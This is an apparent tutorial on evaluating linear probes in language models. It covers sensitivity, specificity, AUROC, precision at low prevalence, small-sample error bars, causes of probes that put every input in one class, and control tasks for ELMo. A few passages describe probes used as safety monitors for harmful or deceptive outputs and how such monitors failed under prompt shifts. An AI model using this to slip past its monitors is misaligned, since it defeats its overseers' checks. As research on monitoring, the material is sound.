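# Interpreting linear probe results in language models: sensitivity, specificity and depth

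## What a linear probe is and how its results are scored

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. Researchers train the probe and leave the model unchanged. If the probe predicts the property correctly on texts outside its training data, the model's internal state contains information about the property in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Researchers use probes to locate such information inside a network and, increasingly, as monitors that need little compute and flag requests that look harmful or answers that look dishonest. In both uses, they evaluate probes with a few scores, most of which are also used in medical testing, and the same probe can do very well on one score and very badly on another.

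### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in most current models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write each layer as two additions to the running vector. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out a normalisation step, the vector after layer ℓ is

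h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

The vector for one token after one layer is an activation. A 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 1,600 activations, and a probe normally uses one of them or an average over the tokens at one layer. The choice of token matters because, as Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread*, the activation at one position can draw on all earlier positions but no later ones. The activation at the first word of a question therefore contains nothing about the rest of the question, and only the last token's activation can reflect all of it.

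### Building a probe

To build a probe for the target "this message asks for medical advice", for example, a researcher collects messages, labels each one yes or no, runs the frozen model on all of them and stores the activations at one layer. Each token in a message has its own activation vector, so the researcher also needs a rule for reducing many vectors to one. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the last token of each sentence, usually the full stop. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared four pooling rules: the mean over tokens, the maximum, the last token, and a weighted sum. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, appended a question about whether the text contained harmful biological information and probed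 the question's final token, where the activations could be expected to combine the relevant information.

The usual classifier is logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The sigmoid converts the sum w·h + b into a probability p between 0 and 1. With a toy activation h = (2, −1), weights w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p is about 0.82. Training chooses w and b to minimize the average loss over the examples, where the loss is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one, usually with a penalty on large weights. This problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

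The penalty is needed because, with 4,000 numbers per activation and only 500 examples, some choice of w and b will almost always sort the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. A training score therefore shows almost nothing, and "linearly decodable" means that the label can be predicted with a linear probe on data not used to train it. Keeping that data separate takes care when examples are related. Laubrock's texts included several AI versions of the same human original, and all versions of one original stayed on the same side of the split so that topic cues could not raise a probe's score.

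Choosing the layer can leak information as well. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes for errors, fits a separate probe at every layer and selects the one with the best cross-validated score. Reporting that same score as the result would overstate the probe's performance, because the best of several dozen scores is partly due to chance. *Why2Speak* (2026) and *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) avoid this by choosing the layer within the training data and using the test data only once. Laubrock fixed the depth at two thirds of the network for comparisons across models.

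### The original purpose

The method comes from research on image classifiers. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) wanted to know what each layer contributes. They compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once without affecting it. The probes measured linear separability, which is how well flat boundaries divide the classes. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error was 99% on the raw image, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every step in between.

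Deeper layers improve the form of the information about the input, but they can't add any. By the data-processing inequality, if Y is computed from X and Z from Y alone, then Z contains at most as much information about X as Y does. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same file as hexadecimal code. Both contain the same information, but a person could quickly recognize the danger only from the photograph.

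Probing studies still routinely plot a depth profile, the curve of probe score against layer number. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers have also adapted probes, originally a diagnostic tool, into safety monitors for detecting high-stakes requests and deceptive intent. A monitor has to decide whether to flag each input, so it can make two kinds of error, false positives and false negatives.

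### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

Suppose the medical-advice probe meets 100 new messages, of which 20 ask for medical advice (the positives) and 80 do not (the negatives). These invented counts sort them by the probability the probe gave:

| Probe's probability | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 6 | 16 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 2 | 24 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 36 |
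| Total | 20 | 80 |

An alarm needs a threshold. At 0.5 the probe flags everything in the top two rows, which gives 18 true positives and 20 false positives. Below the threshold lie 2 false negatives, the positives that the probe missed, and 60 true negatives. These four cells make up the confusion matrix, and the common scores all follow from them:

- Sensitivity is the share of positives that the probe flags: 18/20 = 90%. Other names for it are recall and true-positive rate.
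- Specificity is the share of negatives that the probe leaves alone: 60/80 = 75%. The false-positive rate is the remainder, 25%.
- Accuracy is the share of all inputs with the right label: (18 + 60)/100 = 78%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity: 82.5%.
- Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one: 0.65.

An accuracy of 78% is lower than the 80% a probe would reach on these messages by never flagging anything. That probe would have a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as for any probe that gives every input the same label (a single-class prediction). Youden's J contains the same information on a different scale, with zero in place of 50%. Neither score shows which kind of error a probe makes, so *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review of how to evaluate such tests, recommends reporting sensitivity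 and specificity alongside J.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60% | 95% | 88% | 77.5% | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 75% | 78% | 82.5% | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 45% | 56% | 72.5% | 0.45 |

Accuracy is highest at the strictest of these thresholds, because negatives make up four fifths of the messages. Balanced accuracy is highest at the middle one. The probe's weights are the same in every row, so a comparison between two detectors has to specify how each threshold was chosen. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), for instance, the probes use a fixed threshold of 0.5, while the competing methods use the threshold that maximises J. The probes still have higher accuracy, and their lead is more convincing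 because the choice of thresholds put them at a disadvantage.

### The ROC curve and AUROC

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. The example's curve starts at (0%, 0%), passes through (5%, 60%), (25%, 90%) and (55%, 100%), and ends at (100%, 100%). The area under the curve (AUROC) is 0.90.

That number is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with a tie counted as half. The 20 positives and 80 negatives form 1,600 pairs, and each pair gets one point if the positive scores higher and half a point if the two tie. Each of the 12 positives in the top row scores above 76 negatives and ties with 4, for 78 points. Each of the 6 in the next row gets 68 points, and each of the remaining 2 gets 48. The total is 936 + 408 + 96 = 1,440 points,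 and 1,440/1,600 is 0.90. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) contains a proof that the area under the curve always equals this probability. Each small step to the right along the curve admits a few more negatives, and the height of the curve at that step is the share of positives that score above them. The area is the average of this share over all negatives. A value of 0.5 means that the ranking is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank negatives above positives.

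AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding a constant to b doesn't change it, but can reduce sensitivity at a fixed threshold from 100% to zero. A high AUROC is therefore good evidence that the direction w separates the classes, but it is not evidence that the threshold is well placed.

AUROC also averages over many thresholds that nobody would use. A monitor on heavy traffic has to operate at false-positive rates below 1%, which occupy one hundredth of the curve's width. Cunningham and colleagues, building detectors for requests about biological weapons, considered ordinary AUROC unreliable in that region, so they measured the area with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%. Tyagi and Heimersheim report both AUROC and sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate, which can change in opposite directions. When they trained spam probes on one to ten positive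 emails, adding many negative examples raised the average AUROC on a separate set of text messages by 0.012 but lowered that sensitivity by 0.031.

### When positives are rare

Sensitivity describes how often a positive sets off the alarm. The person who receives the alarm needs to know the reverse: how often an alarm comes from a positive. This share is the precision, or positive predictive value, and it depends on how common positives are. If π is the share of positives among all inputs,

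precision = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)].

A probe with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity produces mostly false alarms when only one input in 1,000 is positive. Among 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 positives and 999 of the 99,900 negatives, so 95 of its 1,094 alarms are correct, or about 9%. The same probe would have a precision of 99% on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Its specificity would have to rise to about 99.9% for even half of its alarms to be correct when one input in 1,000 is positive.

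Darghan, Ruiz-Parra and colleagues (2026) note in *Bayesian Youden index for algorithmic evaluation under class imbalance* that, for medical tests, changing only the share of positives changes predictive values but not sensitivity, specificity or J. AUROC doesn't change either. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives an example of a tool that predicts violence with an AUROC of 0.70. About 70% of its "high-risk" flags are correct if half the people go on to offend, about 25% if a tenth do, and about 10% if 3% do.

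Treating precision as a fixed property of the detector can lead to large errors. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports one detector's precision on three pools of data. In two of them, positives made up 100% and 82% of the items, and precision was 1.00 and 0.91. The average of those two precisions, 0.955, would have been a poor estimate for the third pool, where positives made up only 10.5% of the items and the measured precision was 0.183. The formula above gives 0.177 when applied with the third pool's own share of positives and sensitivity.

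### What a small test set can prove

Test sets for rare or dangerous behaviour are often small. If a probe catches all 20 positives in its test set, its measured sensitivity is 100%, but a probe that misses 14% of positives in the long run would still catch all 20 about one time in 20, since 0.86^20 is roughly 0.05. The upper limit on the true miss rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of positives, so a perfect result on 20 positives is compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 15% (3/20).

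The textbook error bar does not show this. For a measured share θ among N cases, it uses the standard error √(θ(1 − θ)/N), which is zero when θ is 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks and found them too narrow even with 100 items, where nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For the medical-advice probe, it runs from 70% to 97% for sensitivity and from 65% to 83% for specificity, so the second decimal of the probe's balanced accuracy is not meaningful.

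The estimate of sensitivity depends only on the positives, and the estimate of specificity only on the negatives. Ten thousand extra negatives would therefore not narrow the 70% to 97% interval for sensitivity. Near-duplicates also help less than their number suggests. Laubrock's 103 newspaper segments came from only 14 articles, and the error bars there come from resampling whole articles. Testing a probe for a rare target requires far more negatives. A probe with no false alarms on 100 negatives may still have a false-positive rate of 3%. At that rate, only about 3% of alarms would be correct in the one-in-1,000 example. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 negatives with no false alarms.

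### Readable, computed, used

Researchers often use a probe's score to support three different claims: that the target can be read from the activations, that the model computed it, and that the model uses it. Even a precise score on a large test set is direct evidence only about the first claim, and a high score is stronger evidence for that claim than a low score is against it. Barez and colleagues consider it proper to use probes to establish that information is present. They consider it improper to conclude from a low score that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

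A linear probe's success does not by itself show that the model computed the target, because a property may be easy to read from the words before any layer has processed them. *Have I Seen Enough?* concludes from a probe's success that the network had already computed the structure in question, which needs separate evidence. Laubrock asked whether language models can tell human-written from AI-written German texts. On short chat messages, probes in the models' middle-to-late layers reached a median AUROC of about 0.83 (converted here from the paper's measure, d′). A classifier that only counted words reached about 0.89, and a probe on the average input vector, before the first layer, reached about 0.85. These figures give no reason to think that the layers work out authorship, though they do not rule it out.

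Other targets give less clear results. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which probes for answers that flatter the user, a word-frequency classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probes on one model and within 0.03 to 0.08 on another. *Why2Speak* trained such a classifier on the prompt. The probes beat it only modestly before the model reasoned, but by a wide margin afterwards. Relevant information evidently appeared during the reasoning, although a classifier given the text of the reasoning might also detect it. A better score at a deeper layer isn't conclusive either, because Alain and Bengio found that the random, untrained layers of a small digit-recognition network cut probe error from 8% to 2%.

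A model can carry readable information that does not affect its output. When Laubrock asked the post-trained versions of the same models directly who had written the chat messages, their graded answers had AUROCs between about 0.22 and 0.51, so none did noticeably better than chance and several ranked the texts backwards. Changing the activations and watching the output gives stronger evidence. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits the direction of a true/false probe on a Gemma 2 model into many smaller features. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

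Activations can also affect a model's answer even when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines a vision model that counts objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the image patches that contain the objects changed the model's answer, although probes there could recover little about the count. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those patches, but replacing their activations no longer changed the answer.

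## A layer sweep in which some probes put every input in one class

Researchers usually want to know at which layers a property is readable before they ask whether the model uses it. To find out, they run a layer sweep, with one probe per layer, which gives a depth profile. In some sweeps, several probes have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, while others have the reverse.

The sweep below is a constructed example. A researcher runs a 32-layer model on 500 training messages, 400 of which ask for medical advice. A chat template ends every prompt with the same token, and the researcher fits a logistic regression to that token's activations at each layer. The test messages have the same 80:20 mix. "Score" means w·h + b, so a probability threshold of 0.5 is a score threshold of zero.

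| Layer | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| 6 | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| 12 | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| 18 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 24 | 0% | 100% | 20% | 50% |
| 30 | 0% | 100% | 20% | 50% |

These results don't show that the model encodes medical questions early and loses that information by layer 24. Any probe that flags every message has a sensitivity of 100%, as the one at layer 12 does, even if it receives no input. A researcher who picked the layer with the highest sensitivity would reject layer 18, the only one in the table where the probe works. Balanced accuracy prevents that mistake, but it doesn't show why the other six probes fail. It is 50% for all of them, although the causes differ and the target is clearly readable at three of those layers.

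### Weak signal and unequal classes

At layer 2, the activations contain almost no information about the target. If they contained none at all, the best weights would be zero and the probe would consist of its intercept b. Every message would get the same probability p, and with a share π of positives the average loss would be

L = −π log p − (1 − π) log(1 − p).

The derivative of L with respect to b is p − π, so the loss is lowest at p = π, which means b = ln(π/(1 − π)). For π = 0.8, b is ln 4, or about 1.39. The probe gives every message a probability of 0.8, which is above the threshold, so accuracy is 80% and balanced accuracy is 50%.

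A little signal hardly changes this. Suppose that one combination of the activations, x, is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and that the class means are d apart. If x is measured from the midpoint between the means, the ideal score is d·x + ln 4. A message gets a negative label only if x is below −1.39/d, which is far out in the tail when d is small:

| Distance d | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
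|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 97% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 95% | 62% |

One class is four times as common as the other in this mix of messages, so a probe with only weak evidence makes the fewest possible errors by putting every message in the more common class.

Unequal classes often arise when the labels come from the model's own behaviour. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), which probes for gender bias, takes its labels from each model's answers to a benchmark. Accurate models gave few stereotyped or anti-stereotyped answers, so the probes had very few examples of either. To correct for this, the paper weights each example inversely to the frequency of its class. In the constructed sweep, these weights would be 0.625 for each positive and 2.5 for each negative, and the intercept would fall to zero. The layer-2 probe (d = 0.2)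 would then have 54% sensitivity and 54% specificity. Its AUROC would still be 0.56, because class weights stop the probe from putting every input in one class but add no information.

A depth profile is easier to judge if it includes the accuracy of always guessing the larger class. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) plots this baseline for each of its five targets. For the probe that distinguishes refusals from wrong answers, it also reports a balanced accuracy of 0.874 and an AUROC of 0.944, so the probe is not labeling every input "wrong".

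### A token that is the same in every prompt

Layer 0 is the embedding layer, where each token's vector depends only on the token itself. Every prompt ends with the same template token, so the probe receives the same vector every time. It therefore gives every prompt the same score, whatever its weights are, and training sets that score to ln 4. Every positive ties with every negative, so AUROC is exactly 0.5, whereas a probe on noise would give values scattered around 0.5.

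*Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024) shows the effect with [CLS], a special token whose vector often serves as a summary of the input. A classifier on that vector had 50% accuracy at layer 0. At later layers, where attention had brought in information from the rest of the text, accuracy averaged 100% on the training data and 95% on the main test set. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues trained probes for abstract concepts such as ambition and envy on the last token of short texts. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy was close to 50% at the embedding layer and well above it at every later layer. They had expected this, since one token without context cannot express such a concept.

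Some models, including GPT-2, add a position vector at the embedding layer. The final token's vector then varies with prompt length, so a layer-0 probe can beat chance merely because positive prompts tend to be longer.

### Heavy penalties and unfinished training

The activations at layer 6 separate the classes perfectly, but they are small. Suppose one coordinate is +0.1 for every positive and −0.1 for every negative, and training minimizes the average loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)w² with λ = 0.1. The best weight is then about 0.32, which moves the scores only slightly from ln 4, to 1.42 for positives and 1.35 for negatives. The corresponding probabilities are 0.805 and 0.795, so the probe classifies every input as positive even though its AUROC is 1.

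If the same coordinate were 100 times larger, at +10 and −10, training with the same λ would give a weight of about 0.51 and scores of 5.8 and −4.4, and the probe would make no errors. In general, if the activations are multiplied by k, weights k times smaller produce the same scores, and the penalty falls by a factor of k². A value of λ that works well at one layer can therefore make the probe put every input in one class at a layer with smaller activations.

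Activation size does vary this much. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the mean length of the activation vector in Llama-3.2-1B rises from 9.26 at the start of the network to 941.86 at the end. If the difference between the classes grew in the same proportion, the penalty for producing the same scores would be about 10,000 times larger at the start than at the end. Size can also change abruptly. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, measured mean lengths of 393 and 273 at the last two layers of a Qwen2.5 model. These were on different scales because the software library applied a final normalisation step before returning the last layer's activations.

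The usual remedy is to standardise the activations at each layer by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* does this before fitting its probes and compares layers by AUROC, which would have revealed the signal at layer 6. A probe may still need large weights after standardising, because some targets lie along directions where neighbouring values are very close together. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) studies a single attention layer that counts the spaces in a text. It proves that, without normalisation, the limit on vector lengths must grow at least in proportion to the maximum text length for the count to be read correctly after rounding.

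Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, made the penalty on their probes up to 1,000 times stronger and found that the correlation between probe scores and other features of the model stayed stable. This doesn't show that the penalty hardly matters, because a correlation, like AUROC, doesn't change when all scores shrink or shift together. The layer-6 probe would pass the same test even though it flags every message.

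Training that stops too early can produce either pattern, and at layer 30 it produces a sensitivity of zero. Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero. Each step adds η times the average of (y − p)h to the weights and η times the average of (y − p) to the intercept, where η is the step size and y is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. The activations at one layer often have a large mean m. If the differences between messages are small compared with m, each step changes every score by about η(‖m‖² + 1) times the average of (y − p).

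With η = 0.01 and a mean activation of length 100, that factor is about 100. The first step raises every score to about 30, because the average of (y − p) is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Now p is close to 1 for every message and the average is −0.2, so the next two steps lower the scores to 10 and then to −10. At −10, p is close to 0 and the average is 0.8, so the next step raises the scores to 70. They then fall by 20 per step back to −10, and the cycle repeats. If training stops at −10, the probe flags nothing, although 80% of the messages are positive. At a layer where the mean activation has length 10, the factor is about 1 and the scores settle smoothly near 1.39.

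### Scores that all shift together

The probes at layers 12, 18 and 24 learned equally good directions. On the training data, their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2 for positives and −2 for negatives. The test messages come with a different system prompt, which adds roughly the same vector δ to every activation at a given layer. This changes each score by roughly w·δ, where w is the probe's direction. Both w and δ differ between layers, so the change can be positive at one layer, negative at another and close to zero at a third.

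At layer 12 the change is +5. Positives now score around 7 and negatives around 3, so a negative stays below zero only if its score is more than three standard deviations below the class mean. Specificity falls from 97.7% to about 0.1%. AUROC remains 99.8% because the shift doesn't affect the ranking. With or without it, the score of a random positive minus that of a random negative is normal with mean 4 and standard deviation √2. At layer 24 the change is −5, so positives score around −3 and the probe misses nearly all of them.

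Deployed monitors have had similar problems. Google's misuse probes flagged almost nothing or almost everything on very long prompts. Jailbreak detectors run on real user traffic ranked requests well but detected attacks poorly at a fixed threshold.

### A test set with one class

Sometimes a working probe puts every input in one class because the test set contains only that class. If the test set has no negatives, specificity is undefined (0/0), and scikit-learn by default prints a warning and reports such a rate as 0. A perfect probe can therefore appear in a results table with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. AUROC is also undefined, since there are no positive-negative pairs to compare. A test set can end up with only positives when a data file lists all positives before all negatives and the researcher splits it without shuffling.

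Leaving out the affected class is better than recording a zero for it. In *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Dong and Zhong (2026) compared models that identify cell types from gene activity. They excluded three types of pancreas cell from every metric because those types did not occur in the test set.

### Scores below chance

Some probes have a balanced accuracy far below 50%, the score for putting every input in one class. A probe can score 0% even on data without any signal, so these low scores don't establish that the model encodes the target in reverse.

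An exercise from aimacode, which accompanies a widely used AI textbook, has 100 positives and 100 negatives. It uses leave-one-out evaluation, in which each example in turn serves as the test set for a classifier trained on the other 199. A classifier that always guesses the larger class in its training data is wrong every time, because removing the test example leaves 99 examples of its class and 100 of the other. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) credits this observation to Kohavi in 1995.

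The result is exactly zero only when the classes are exactly equal in size. *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026) analyses labels that come from independent coin flips, where the majority guess is right half the time on average. With 200 flips, the classes are equal in only about 6% of cases. But researchers often create the problem by balancing their data on purpose.

Leave-one-out cross-validation can lower a pooled AUROC at any class balance. Holding out a positive lowers the share of positives in the training data and holding out a negative raises it, so a probe that has learned only its intercept scores every positive slightly below every negative and gets an AUROC of 0. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, fitted penalised logistic regressions to random numbers with random labels and obtained an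 average AUROC of 0.23, where a fair evaluation would give 0.5. The bias disappears if a random example of the class opposite to the test example is also removed from each training set. On 49 real datasets, this correction raised the median AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81. The bias is largest for heavily penalised models because their predictions stay close to the training average, so tuning the penalty with leave-one-out tends to select one that is too weak.

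Ordinary random splits can cause the same problem. In the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) trained truth probes on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights, and some had accuracies below 50%. A commenter asked how that was possible, since a probe that finds nothing should at worst predict the more common class. The probes were trained on 2,400 of 3,000 statements about cities, and each example had 5,120 numbers, so a probe could fit accidental patterns.

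The explanation in the comments was that the training and test sets were not independent. Suppose that ten statements mention India, five true and five false, and that the training set gets all five true ones and three false ones. A probe can then learn that statements about India tend to be true. The two left for testing are both false, so the probe gets both wrong. In a balanced dataset, any accidental pattern in the training set is reversed in the test set. A commenter suggested drawing both sets with replacement, which removes the dependence but allows some statements to appear in both. Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 generated texts to check that accuracies far below 50% do not occur in larger datasets.

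The effect is stronger when the data consist of matched pairs. Yen trained probes to detect conflicts between a text and the model's own knowledge, using two versions of each example, one with a conflict and one without. A random split often put one version in the training set and its near-copy, with the opposite label, in the test set. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4% with the random split and 56% when Yen kept both versions on the same side of the split.

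A low score can therefore lead to a wrong conclusion about how a model stores information. In preliminary experiments for *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026), linear models did worse than chance on later layers. The paper attributes this to non-linear encoding and treats the success of a non-linear classifier as confirmation. Non-linear encoding would explain why a linear model fails to beat chance, but usually not why it does worse. One exception is a dataset with positives at (0,1) and (1,0) and negatives at (0,0) and (1,1), where a linear classifier trained on any three points will normally mislabel the fourth. *The Same Analysis Approach* discusses datasets of this kind under the name "antilearning". Without evidence of such a structure, dependence between training and test data or a poorly scaled penalty would be at least as plausible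 an explanation. The non-linear classifier's success doesn't confirm non-linear encoding, because the two methods also respond differently to activation size.

### A classifier that missed a readable cell type

In Dong and Zhong's study, a classifier never found a class that a probe could partly recover. They fine-tuned three models on cells from patients with multiple sclerosis, each with a classifier on top that assigns a cell to the type with the highest score. Such a classifier may never predict a rare type, which gives a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100% for that type. They measured performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is zero when a classifier identifies no cell of the type correctly.

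One rare cell type, oligodendrocyte C, had three cells in the training set and 34 in the test set. With the model Geneformer, the classifier's F1 on this type was 0.000 under all six loss functions. A linear probe with balanced class weights reached 0.175 on Geneformer's embeddings, the vectors it computes for each cell. With another model, scGPT, the best classifier reached 0.329 and the probe 0.465. Dong and Zhong conclude that the way the classifier was trained is part of the problem.

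That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. The probe was trained and tested by cross-validation within the test set, so it had about 27 training examples of oligodendrocyte C, while the classifier had three. The probe's training data also included cells from the patients it was tested on, whereas the classifier was tested on new patients. Two simpler methods trained on the raw gene data also had an F1 of zero, which is consistent with a shortage of examples. The probe does show that the embeddings partly separate this cell type, but it is unknown whether any classifier could have learned the separation from three cells.

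The evidence is better for microglia, another rare type. With the standard loss, Geneformer's classifier had an F1 of zero in every run, while the probe reached 0.844 on the same embeddings. Retraining the model with losses that give rare types more weight raised the classifier's F1 to between 0.84 and 0.87 without additional cells, so the training set was sufficient and the zero F1 came from the standard loss.

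### No readable signal or a misplaced threshold

AUROC is the most useful first check on a probe that puts every input in one class, but it needs a baseline. Yen applied the knowledge-conflict probes to a new task with 108 positives and 62 negatives and compared them with random directions. The probe at layer 19 had an AUROC of 0.91, but about one random direction in 40 reached 0.92 or more. Retraining on shuffled labels gives another baseline. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compares each layer's balanced accuracy with that of 200 such runs, and from layer 16 onward the probe trained on the true labels scored higher than all of them.

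Three further measurements help to identify the cause. The first is the spread of the scores, which is zero for a constant input and tiny for a probe trained with too heavy a penalty. The second is training accuracy, which helps to distinguish a shift in the data from a failure to learn. A probe affected by a shift did well on its training data, while a training accuracy below the majority class's share suggests unfinished training. A training accuracy near 100% with a test AUROC near 0.5 means that the probe has memorised noise. For the third, the researcher can keep w, choose a new b on labelled examples from the test distribution, and measure balanced accuracy on other examples from it. Changing b can't improve the ranking, so any large gain comes from moving the threshold.

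For the six failed probes in the constructed sweep, with an assumed AUROC of 0.70 for the unfinished one, the measurements are:

| Layer and cause | AUROC | Spread of scores (standard deviation) | Training accuracy | Balanced accuracy with new b | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: same vector in every prompt | 0.500 | 0 | 80% | 50% | No readable signal |
| 2: weak signal | 0.556 | 0.2 | 80% | 54% | Almost no readable signal |
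| 6: penalty too heavy | 1.000 | 0.03 | 80% | 100% | Misplaced threshold; standardise and refit |
| 12: scores shifted up | 0.998 | 1.9 | 98% | 98% | Misplaced threshold |
| 24: scores shifted down | 0.998 | 1.9 | 98% | 98% | Misplaced threshold |
| 30: unfinished training | 0.70 | 1.0 | 20% | 64% | Some readable signal; finish training before judging |

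## Part-of-speech probes on ELMo: how much the probe learns by itself

Several failed probes in the constructed sweep made the activations look less informative than they were. A probe can also make them look more informative than they are, because it learns from its labels and may pick up a rule that the model never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect on ELMo, a 2018 language model that passes a vector for each word through two recurrent layers. Recurrent layers are an older design that processes a sentence word by word.

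### A task with random answers

The task was to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or adjective. The training data consisted of about 950,000 words from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-labelled English sentences. A linear probe computes a score w·h + b for each tag and predicts the tag with the highest score.

A probe can do well at part-of-speech tagging without detecting any grammar in ELMo. Most English words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe that can identify the word from its vector only has to memorise each word's usual tag. Testing on new sentences doesn't reveal this memorisation, because they consist mostly of the same words.

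Hewitt and Liang therefore built a control task that a probe can solve only by memorising. They assigned a random tag to each distinct word, or word type, and used that tag for every occurrence. If "love" was assigned "adverb", it was tagged as an adverb in both "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". ELMo can't have learned these assignments, because they did not exist when it was trained. A probe that memorised perfectly would correctly tag every test word that also occurs in the probe's training data and do no better than chance on the rest.

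Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. On ELMo's first layer, Hewitt and Liang compared the linear probe with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with one or more hidden layers:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

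The large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 21 on the random ones, so its small advantage on the real tags may come from its greater capacity to memorise. Its selectivity fell to 4.1 with dropout, a popular remedy for overfitting that switches off random units during training. This makes sense, because a memorised word list also works on the test sentences, so memorising it isn't overfitting. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy.

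The control score shows how much the probe could memorise, not how much of its real score came from memorising. The probe has to learn each word's random tag separately, but real tags follow patterns, so a probe that learns what nouns have in common doesn't need to memorise every noun. A selectivity of 26 therefore doesn't mean that ELMo contributes 26 points of the accuracy and the probe the other 71.

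### The more accurate layer was less selective

Earlier studies had found that probes predict parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggests that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with linear probes and added an untrained recurrent network that receives ELMo's trained word embeddings:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
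|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The first layer leads by 0.6 points on the real tags and by 6 on the random ones. It is closer to the input, so the word's identity is probably easier to read there, and that alone could explain the small lead on the real tags. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019), a blog post about the paper, Hewitt writes that the result does not confirm this explanation and "merely reopens the question". A more direct test would compare the layers on words whose tag depends on context, or on words absent from the probe's training data.

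### Why a perfect training score proves nothing

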